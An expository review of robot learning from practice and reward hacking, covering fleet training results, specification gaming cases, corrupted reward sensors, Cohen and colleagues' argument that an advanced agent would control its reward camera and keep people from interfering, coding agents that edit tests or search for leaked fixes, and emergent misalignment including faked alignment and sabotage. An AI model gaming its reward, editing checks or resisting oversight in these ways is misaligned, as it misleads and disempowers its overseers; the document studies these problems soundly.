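RECAP combines interventions with trial and error. After each attempt, a person's assessment determines whether it counts as a success. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty at the end of a failed attempt, so the best return comes from succeeding quickly. A second model, the value function $V$, learns to look at the camera images and predict the return from that point on. Training then scores each action by its advantage, which compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function had predicted:

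$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts that a robot making espresso is 100 steps from finishing, so $V = -100$. Fifty steps later, it predicts 40 more. The advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule. If the robot had instead picked up the coffee holder at a bad angle, the value function might predict another 120 steps, giving an advantage of −70. The bad grip gets the negative advantage even if the visible failure comes later, when the holder won't fit into the machine.

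The policy trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". During deployment, the robot's instructions include the positive label. Corrective actions from people always get the positive label, which Amin and colleagues say is reasonable if experts always provide good corrections.

The tests of RECAP covered folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The main comparison was with the same model after training on demonstrations of each task but before practice on the robot. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and the harder laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90% on everything except the harder laundry task. Two other reinforcement learning methods, given the same data from the T-shirt and shorts task, did much worse than RECAP.

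For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human intervention, and successes per hour rose by 50%. For box assembly, each round had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues found interventions useful mainly for large mistakes, because taking over is disruptive and even experts do it inconsistently, while the robots improved their speed and fine detail through practice.

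### Practice across a fleet

Wang and colleagues wanted one policy to improve at eight tasks at once. Four involved restocking a grocery shop. The other four were making tea, making juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and each typically took three to five minutes. They began with 652.5 hours of recorded data. About half was demonstrations, and another 188 hours came from people deliberately exploring how the tasks could go wrong. Sixteen robots then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of new experience, and received updated versions of the policy as they worked.

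| Training method | Average over eight tasks | Average over the four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, before fleet practice | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, after fleet practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The abstract calls the 0.95 a success rate, but for the long tasks it is an average over the steps of the task, with half marks for a step that needed a second try. A robot could score 0.9 at making tea and still rarely complete every step on the first try. The comparison with the other methods also isn't quite even, because Wang and colleagues' method could learn from the recorded failures and the deliberate exploration, while the others made little or no use of them. The cleanest evidence that practice helps is the rise from 0.79 to 0.91 on the long tasks.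 On tea-making, HG-DAgger scored slightly lower than demonstrations alone, at 0.60 against 0.64, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be due to inconsistent corrections.

The human effort in this study is hard to assess because Wang and colleagues don't report how often operators took over, which they did when they judged it necessary. People also had to label each attempt as a success or failure and clean up after each pot of tea.

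*Learning from Fleet Experience* more clearly separates the effect of human corrections from that of practice. Each of its five tasks had its own policy: arranging flowers, folding clothes, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. Each policy was tested in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data. Average success rose from 36.3% after demonstrations to 81.0% after human corrections (HG-DAgger) and 97.3% after practice (FERT), compared with roughly 81% for human operators steering the robots by remote control.

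FERT uses up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before a failed attempt ended. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, then trains more often on what those robots did next. In a phone-packing test with 16 robots, switching off this search cut success from 86.7% to 64.2%. With only eight robots, FERT made the policies for phone packing and stool assembly worse.

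The largest run used 96 robots for phone packing. In one working day they completed 9,834 attempts over about 660 robot-hours, including pauses, and success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Nobody demonstrated the task or corrected the robots during this run, but people labelled the attempts, watched for danger and reset the scenes, handling about 24 attempts a minute across the fleet. The earlier HG-DAgger stage depended much more on operators, who were in control for 40 to 75% of the recorded frames, depending on the task.

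Practice can also replace human correction by teaching a program when to use automatic helpers. Lin and colleagues trained a program to decide when a helper should take over control of a robot arm, and which helper to use. Human intervention fell to 0.77%, compared with 54% for a leading method that relies on an operator, while average success over five tasks rose from 84% to 90%. The program learns from the task reward minus a penalty for using the helpers. An operator might also step in because the arm was getting too close to someone's hand, but the program isn't trained to do this unless the reward covers it.

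### Better skills or different aims?

These projects are good evidence for the optimistic claim as it applies to competence. When people can tell success from failure and reset the scene, robots can correct many of their own mistakes within hours or days. Some of the improvement carries over to new conditions. The fleet policies worked on robots that weren't used in training, and Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home.

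But almost all the measurements are of whether the robot finishes a task and how quickly. Wang and colleagues say that their method doesn't explicitly model safety during execution. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does count some careless behaviour as failure. For instance, moving the vase more than 2 cm fails the flower task, and poking the table fails the stool task. A high success rate therefore requires some care, but the tests don't show whether a robot that is gentle with this vase would be gentle with a different fragile object.

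Of the three, RECAP comes closest to correcting an unwanted habit, in a test with a T-shirt. The robot could fold shirts, but it often left the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues changed the definition of success to require a centred collar facing up, then ran two rounds of 600 attempts. The new policy succeeded 97% of the time, without any interventions or extra demonstrations. This is encouraging because people changed the robot's behaviour simply by changing what counted as success. However, both training and testing used a single orange T-shirt that always started in the same position, so it is unclear whether the robot learned to keep collars up or learned a sequence of movements for that shirt.

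DAgger's guarantee covers only the states that the learned policy reaches in the environment where it trained. With enough corrections, a robot trained in one kitchen should stop leaving a knife at the edge of the counter there, but the guarantee gives no reason to expect the same care with a pan of hot oil in another kitchen.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether physical corrections change a robot's aims in a way that lasts. Researchers could correct the robot only for the knife, then test it with hot oil, scissors and a glass bottle in kitchens it hadn't seen. They would record where it left each object and, separately, whether it finished the job, and compare it with a robot that had practised for just as long without the corrections. None of the three projects ran a test like this, so they leave the question open.

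Researchers have tested something similar in text agents, with mixed results. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways to reduce misbehaviour in older versions of the company's model, Claude. Training on cases like those in a test improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits, which is much like teaching a robot about one counter. Training Claude to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the situation. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

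Text agents can be hard to correct too. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that it matters whether training includes reasons as well as examples of the right action. Text agents can learn from written explanations, which have the same form as their ordinary training data, whereas the robot methods above reduce a correction to movements and a verdict.

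Many VLAs start from language models, so they might also be able to learn from explanations. Someone could tell the robot why the knife shouldn't be there, or train it on written accounts of household accidents. But the explanation would have to influence the robot's movements, not just its words, and Foutter and colleagues found that driving models' movements often improved when their explanations did not.

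## Does the real world prevent reward hacking?

The robots in the fleet experiments improved because somebody could tell whether each attempt had worked. According to a common argument, robots have an advantage over text agents here. Simulators and test suites are programs, so they have bugs that an agent can learn to exploit during training. On this view, the physical world has no such bugs, and a robot can't get credit for lifting a cup that is still on the table.

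That is true of the cup, but the robot's reward comes from a measurement, such as a camera image, a force reading or a person's judgment, and measurements can be wrong. So whether the real world prevents reward hacking depends on what the agent exploits.

| What the agent exploits | Example | Where it happened | Could a real robot do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug in simulated physics | Agents ride on boxes that should not move | Simulation | No |
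| A badly written task reward | An arm flips a block instead of stacking it | Simulation | Yes |
| A property of real hardware that nobody modelled | A circuit depends on parts with no connection to its output | Hardware | Yes |
| A measurement | Circuits pick up radio noise and pass for oscillators | Hardware | Yes |

### Bugs in simulated physics

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found surprising solutions. In one, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among boxes and ramps. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall. In another account, an agent practised inside a neural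 network that imitated the video game Doom. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, but these did not work in the real game.

The optimistic argument is right that a robot learning on hardware can't use any of these tricks. If it learned one in simulation first, the trick would fail on the real machine, and the failure would usually be obvious.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn against taking too much comfort from this in *Specification gaming*, DeepMind's account of around 60 such cases. One of their examples is a simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking. They argue that the underlying problem was the designer's false assumption about the physics, and that designers make false assumptions about the real world too. For instance, the designer of a traffic-routing system might assume that the road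 network's software has no security holes. Their argument seems stronger for software connected to the world than for a robot arm and a cup.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

In the flipped-block example, from the same collection, researchers wanted a simulated arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it. A real arm could do this just as easily, even with a perfect height sensor, because the fault is in the reward rule. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up. A designer could easily forget one of these conditions.

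Another common source of trouble is reward shaping, which rewards the agent for intermediate progress because it reaches the final goal too rarely to learn from. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats. According to Dharna and colleagues, it scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

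There is a safe form of shaping. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered so far, and pays only for changes in it:

$$\text{shaping reward} = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after $s$. With $\gamma = 1$, a boat that returns to where it started gains no net shaping reward. This form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can't correct a wrong final goal.

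Better rules also have a theoretical limit. A reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, on large sets of policies, such as all those that choose actions probabilistically, an unhackable reward must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. If the set is finite, imperfect but unhackable rewards do exist under mild conditions. The theorem shows only that a hack exists, not that training will find it, and it applies equally to robots and chatbots.

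### Real physics, used in unexpected ways

The physical world also gives an agent more effects to exploit than any simulator does. The clearest demonstrations are fairly old experiments in which evolutionary search designed electronic circuits by testing many candidates on real hardware and recombining the best.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary search to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip and no clock. After two to three weeks, the search produced one that seemed to do this perfectly. Thompson then froze the cells one at a time to see which ones mattered. Freezing some of them made the circuit work less well, even though they had no connecting path to the output. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic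 fields.

Thompson's circuit shows that a search on real hardware can use effects that nobody put in a model. It wasn't an example of reward hacking, because it did what Thompson wanted.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe a similar experiment in which some circuits did cheat. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, at a target frequency of 25 kHz. A circuit whose output was above 60 Hz received the score

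$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $k$ a constant, and $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ a measure of how steady the frequency was. The first term rewarded any strong output, even noise, because earlier attempts without it had never got started. In other words, it was a shaping reward.

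Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, but some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate steadily. They used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The instruments took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough for that long. Sampling for longer would probably have revealed that these circuits were not real oscillators.

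In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current was flowing to ground through the instrument. The oscilloscope had become part of the circuit, which could not happen in a simulator unless somebody had modelled the oscilloscope.

### Sensors that robots can fool

The radio, which isn't a robot, is the closest well-documented physical case. Cases in which a robot on real hardware learned to fool its own sensors are hard to find. In one popular story, which began as a social media post, an owner rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting things, and it learned to drive backwards because its bump sensors were all at the front. The story is plausible but anecdotal. The hand that blocked the camera's view in OpenAI's 2017 project was simulated.

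Research on mitigating the problem provides more evidence. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives simulated robots sensor faults based on real ones. In one case, hitting the ground hard while moving fast adds a false bonus to the reward, just as an impact might disturb a legged robot's motion sensor. In another, a running robot gains a bonus by dipping its front end, because a downward-facing speed sensor overestimates speed when it is too close to the ground. A robot could therefore increase its reward by stamping or crouching, which wouldn't look like deception to someone watching.

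Designers of real robot systems also plan for reward hacking. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots on hardware, can use a classifier that estimates the probability of success from an image. According to its documentation, a policy may find images that the classifier wrongly rates as successes. One remedy is to add every state the policy visits to the classifier's examples of failure and retrain the classifier repeatedly. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) instead has the robot ask a person to label a modest number of states as success or failure.

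It is therefore unclear whether sensor hacking on hardware is rare or few people have looked for it. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot behaviour, calls the question of how far a robot policy can be optimised against a learned evaluator "largely undeveloped". *CriticHack* (2026) provides some evidence, finding that training on such evaluators increased both success and wrong-object failures.

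### Rewards for driving

No sensor measures good driving, so researchers write a formula that adds up terms such as progress, speed and collisions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight checks to the formulas in 19 research papers and studied ten of them in detail. They did this without running a car or a simulator.

| Check | What they found |
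|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the 8 studied in detail showed that it was safe |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 formulas scored a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | None of the 9 demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17 |
| Has a policy learned a loophole? | No catastrophic ones, but one car stuck to the middle of the track because the formula paid for it |
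| Does it leave out something important? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count something twice? | No count; separate penalties for collisions and repairs would overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 of the teams that described their process |
| Is the description incomplete? | 9 of 10 papers |

The third check needs a little arithmetic. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip. There is some probability of success $p$ at which the formula gives the same average score to driving and to staying parked:

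$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and loses 105 points for a crash. Parking scores 0, completing the trip scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 105 = −100. Driving breaks even with parking when the car completes ten trips for every crash, or about 105 km of driving. Even a car that crashes every 110 km therefore scores higher on average by driving than by parking. For driving to outscore parking only when the car averages more than a million kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be about a million points.

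The most cautious of the nine formulas would still approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for the drunk teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which they say people shouldn't judge by the standards of real roads.)

Researchers use small penalties because a car that loses a million points per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest recording the true penalty separately and training with a smaller one that increases as the car improves. This would keep a temporary training aid from becoming the car's permanent goal.

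These formulas came from research papers, not commercial driverless cars, and a crash during such research could easily be a competence failure. But the flaw in the formulas is an alignment problem, because more skill wouldn't remove it. A car that perfectly optimised one of the seven worst formulas would choose a trip certain to end in a crash over staying parked.

The trial-and-error tuning partly supports the optimistic claim. Knox and colleagues suspect that it explains the absence of catastrophic loopholes, since designers would notice a car driving in circles and change the formula. They also warn that a formula tuned this way may work only in the conditions where its designers watched it. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards beyond these eight checks, and considered some of them impractical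 to do by hand for a task as complicated as driving.

### What an agent can learn from a false signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows why a robot, however intelligent, cannot in general work out for itself that a reward reading is false. In the paper's example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the highest possible reading.

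Let $\dot{R}(s)$ be the true reward in state $s$, between 0 and 1. The robot sees only

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C_s$ describes what the sensor does to the reward in that state. In most states it changes nothing. In the shower it turns every value into 1.

In a mirror-image world, the true reward is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the sensor turns each value $x$ into $C_s(1 - x)$. The two reversals cancel out, so the robot sees the same readings in both worlds and behaves the same way. But its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. If it leaves the shower to bake cakes, it could be in the world where the cake readings are false and showering was best.

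Everitt and colleagues measure how badly a policy does by its regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with one that knows which world it is in. If every kind of corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

Real sensors are rarely that bad, so the paper also considers worlds in which only a few states are corrupt and good states are common and easy to reach. Even there, an agent that tries to maximise the true reward can do almost as badly as possible. This is because it learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it never gets evidence that the shower's reading is wrong.

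Information from elsewhere can solve this. For example, a person in the kitchen could tell the robot the true reward for standing in the shower. If at most $q$ states corrupt the information the robot receives there, it can learn every true reward as long as it can find out about each state either from a place known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different places. With one corrupt state, three places are enough, because at least two of the three reports will be correct and the robot can go with the majority. Everitt and colleagues suggest careful human evaluations in a laboratory, or stories that convey what people value. Watching people act helps less, because it tends to reveal only the value of states close to the current one.

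"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a house robot that gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. One remedy the paper suggests is optimising less hard. If the robot picks at random among many high-scoring states instead of going for the highest, it will probably miss the shower. When 0.1% of states have corrupt rewards and good states are plentiful, this reduces the worst-case regret from nearly 1 per step to about 0.06.

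The voting result assumes that errors depend on where the robot is when it gets the information, not on which state the information is about. This assumption fits errors caused by a short circuit better than those caused by a blind spot. Three cameras that all miss the space under the sofa would give the same wrong answer. A second measurement is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first, as counting the glasses in the cupboard or weighing the rubbish would. Physical tasks often allow this because an event such as a broken glass changes many things that somebody could measure.

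### The vault and the sheet of paper

Even good sensors may not prevent reward hacking if an agent understands them better than its evaluators do. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu give a hypothetical example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault's doors, traps and other machinery. People judge its plans by camera footage, and training favours plans that leave the diamond visible on screen. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

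The system's own predictions might reflect the theft, so people could train it to answer questions about the diamond. But it could score well on those questions either by reporting what happened or by reporting what a person watching the footage would believe. The two approaches give different answers only when people can't check. Extra cameras make a theft harder to hide but don't remove this ambiguity. This is a thought experiment, but it is useful here because the ambiguity remains even though the diamond is a physical object.

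In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) go further and predict what a very capable agent would do. Suppose a box displays a number showing how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads the number and passes it on as the reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses. The reward could depend on the number on the box, or on whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. The reward is then 1, which only the second hypothesis predicts. After that, the best plan for getting reward is to control what the camera sees and keep people from interfering. In an article for The Decoder, they concluded that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

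The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its world, and it must plan rationally, including planning experiments. It must not start with a strong bias towards the first hypothesis, and the experiment must have little downside. Some sequence of actions must also secure the reward, and the agent must be able to beat the people who try to stop it. No current robot comes close to meeting all of these conditions.

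One objection, raised in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, is that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but it doesn't necessarily produce a plan to obtain reward. For example, a laundry robot that has practised folding mostly folds. This is a good reason to doubt that the argument applies to today's robots, but it is less reassuring about future agents that do plan around their reward.

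A second response is to change the agent's design. In Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, an agent judges future plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. This does not remove the incentive to use the sheet of paper, which changes only the function's input, so the current function would still give the plan a high score. Cohen and colleagues discuss other remedies, including imitation and the kind of random choice that Everitt and colleagues favour, and have concerns about all of them.

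Krakovna and colleagues argue that the real world may instead give an agent more ways to hack its reward. In a sandboxed simulation, the agent can't reach the code that computes its reward, but in the real world every reward depends on some physical object, such as a camera, a computer or a person, that the agent may be able to act on.

### Coding agents that look for the answer

A coding agent can often access its evaluator as well. Its reward usually depends on whether its code passes a set of tests, which measure whether the code works. Some agents have edited or deleted the tests, written code that recognises the test inputs, or made the program exit early and report success.

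Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested for another shortcut. Developers often build training tasks from old bugs in public software. If they copy the project carelessly, the later fix remains in its history, and an agent can find it there instead of solving the problem. Gui gave recent models 20 difficult tasks from Linux and two other large projects, with three attempts at each. Gui had removed the later history and the agents had no network access, so they could not look up the fixes.

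Nearly every model searched for a leaked answer anyway. The agents usually began with an honest attempt. When that stalled, they looked through the project's history, then in some cases its raw storage, and finally the rest of the computer. The searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui believes the models learned this habit in training environments where the answer did leak, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The counts may include some innocent behaviour. For example, Gui's most serious category includes listing the installed software packages, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons.

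The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts rewriting tests and exploiting camera angles in the same category, because in both cases the agent alters the channel through which people check its work. But the remedies are quite different. Developers can run the tests on a separate computer that the coding agent can't touch and delete the leaked history from every copy at once. A robot's cameras have to be on the robot or in the room where it works. Developers can put some cameras out of the robot's reach, but they can't stop it from moving objects in front of them.

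### Does reward hacking spread?

A robot that learns to hide broken glass might also learn to cheat in general, which is a greater worry than the hiding itself. Researchers call this kind of generalization emergent misalignment in language models, where training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

Anthropic found that learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat, through training documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding tasks that the company had used for real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, although none of this was part of the coding tasks. Ordinary safety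 training improved its behaviour in conversations but not in its work as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but this mostly didn't lead to other misbehaviour. This suggests that the other misbehaviour came partly from how the model interpreted cheating.

Other results suggest that such spread is not automatic. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that rewarding wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception without causing broad misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping training early let models learn a narrow task without becoming misaligned more widely. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that bad behaviour was strongest on prompts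 that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of models and data, the average rank correlation between distance from the training data and misbehaviour was −0.73.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether reward hacking spreads this way in robots. The nearest work is *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which studies models that process both images and text. Many VLAs start from such models, so the risk is plausible. If Li and colleagues' pattern carried over, a robot rewarded for hiding glass would be more likely to hide a stain or a broken plate than to give malicious advice. But a policy that outputs only movements may never associate its actions with cheating, so reward hacking might not spread at all.

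## What happens when a robot is trained on a camera-based reward?

The fleet experiments relied on people to label every attempt, which is expensive. Many researchers now use a learned visual reward instead, a model that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and the instruction. These models can teach robots real skills, but they can also teach a robot to perform the instructed action on the wrong object.

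### How a model scores an attempt

The older alternative to human scoring is a hand-written rule. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, note that such rules often rely on fragile tricks, such as tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image. Each new task also needs a new rule, whereas a vision-language model can in principle score any task someone can describe in a sentence.

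In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built three scorers from the same vision-language model. The first compares two frames from an attempt and gives +1 if the later frame is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away. The second estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The third gives 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The training labels are based on when a frame appears in a recording, so a frame 70% of the way through a successful recording counts as 70% progress. People therefore don't have to label frames, but the robot is rewarded when the scene resembles a late stage of the task. In simulated tests, the progress scorer improved robot policies the most.

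Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, trained models to watch a robot's whole attempt at a task and score it from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (everything the instruction asked for). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to create examples of failure. They cut some successful videos short and kept others whole but changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot.

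They then tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, using scores that people had checked. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google had trained for robotics, was at 0.91. Newer general-purpose models have come out since. Errors also varied widely around these averages, and RoboReward 8B was off by 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot.

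Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test trials for each result:

| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the 10-point gap between RoboReward and a person on the drawer task could easily be chance. But the improvement over the starting policy is large, and nobody had to score the practice attempts. In simulation, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that progress on their benchmark is a meaningful guide to real-world usefulness.

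### Mistakes that training can reinforce

A reward model can mark a good attempt as a failure or a bad one as a success. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that the second error does more harm, because it makes an agent overestimate how close it is to the goal. Their proof concerns only an upper limit on how far the agent falls short, and their experiments used games and grid worlds.

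Gumbsch and colleagues found many false passes in simulated robot tasks. They used a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL, to judge whether a robot arm had moved a can to the right place. It passed every clip in which the robot had succeeded, but also 26.1% of the clips in which the robot hadn't finished, often because the robot had already picked up the can. In a nut-fitting task, the predicted reward rose during training even though the robot never succeeded.

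The remedy was to have a second model repeatedly rewrite the instruction, testing each version on a few demonstrations. For the can task, the best version eliminated the false passes on those demonstrations but also failed 31.2% of the real successes. Some of the winning instructions were odd, such as one that described a blue stick as red, apparently because it looked red to the model. On a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success rule. However, the demonstrations all ended in success, so the only failures available for tuning were unfinished attempts, and none showed a robot putting the lid on the wrong pot.

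Rewording an instruction can change the reward a robot gets for the same video, even when the meaning stays the same. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, collected 2,390 recorded attempts and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. In one example, two instructions both told the robot to put a radish in a pink bowl, and they differed only in whether the order of the steps was expressed with "then" or "after". A reward model gave the same video a 1 for one wording and a 5 for the other. When the paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory verdicts on 61% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16% and RoboReward 8B on 11%. RoboReward may have had an advantage because the recordings came from its own benchmark.

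Models that contradicted themselves more also did worse at picking the best of 20 attempts. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, but extra training that penalised inconsistency cut one small model's rate from 20% to 6%. A robot practising a single task usually gets the same wording every time, so this fault may mean that it learns the task from one person's phrasing but not another's, rather than showing up as noise.

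The most worrying errors for alignment are those in which the robot competently does something nobody asked for. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a rival reward model of the same name, reported that RoboReward gave high scores to attempts on the wrong object, and that these scores reinforced the wrong behaviour during training. *CriticHack* (October 2026) found the same weakness in Robometer and studied it in much more detail.

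### The wrong drawer

The main task in *CriticHack* was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. If the robot failed at the task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the researchers counted the attempt as a wrong-object failure. In most other failures, the robot achieved very little.

The robot used a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a short sequence of movements over several rounds. The policy had already learned from demonstrations, without a reward model. After each practice attempt, Robometer received eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and its estimate of the probability of success became the reward. Each training run had 5,040 attempts. The researchers then tested the policy from 512 fixed starting conditions and classified the results using the simulator's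 record of the drawers, which was not available to Robometer.

They also trained the same starting policy, in the same way and for just as long, on a ground-truth reward based on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. Before training, the policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and had wrong-object failures 14.1% of the time. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
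|---|---|---|
| Robometer's probability of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Actual position of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs and in three repeat runs on another machine. The effect was smaller with a different starting policy and drawer layout, where Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points.

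When trained on the ground-truth reward, the same policy much more often opened the middle drawer without opening the upper one, so lack of skill doesn't explain the result. The policy learned the bad habit because the camera-based reward reinforced it, which makes this an alignment failure, though it began as a competence failure in the evaluator. Robometer doesn't reliably distinguish which drawer an instruction refers to. With the instruction changed to "open the top drawer", it still gave a higher average score to attempts that had opened the middle one (0.75 against 0.60). With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so they did depend on the general kind of task. RoboReward 8B also scored the middle drawer higher when the instruction named the top one, despite its training on videos with altered instructions.

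The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Each condition had 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training on the actual drawer position | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more common with Robometer than with the ground-truth reward (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0 points). The increase in success from 10.8% to 17.5% is less certain and could be due to chance.

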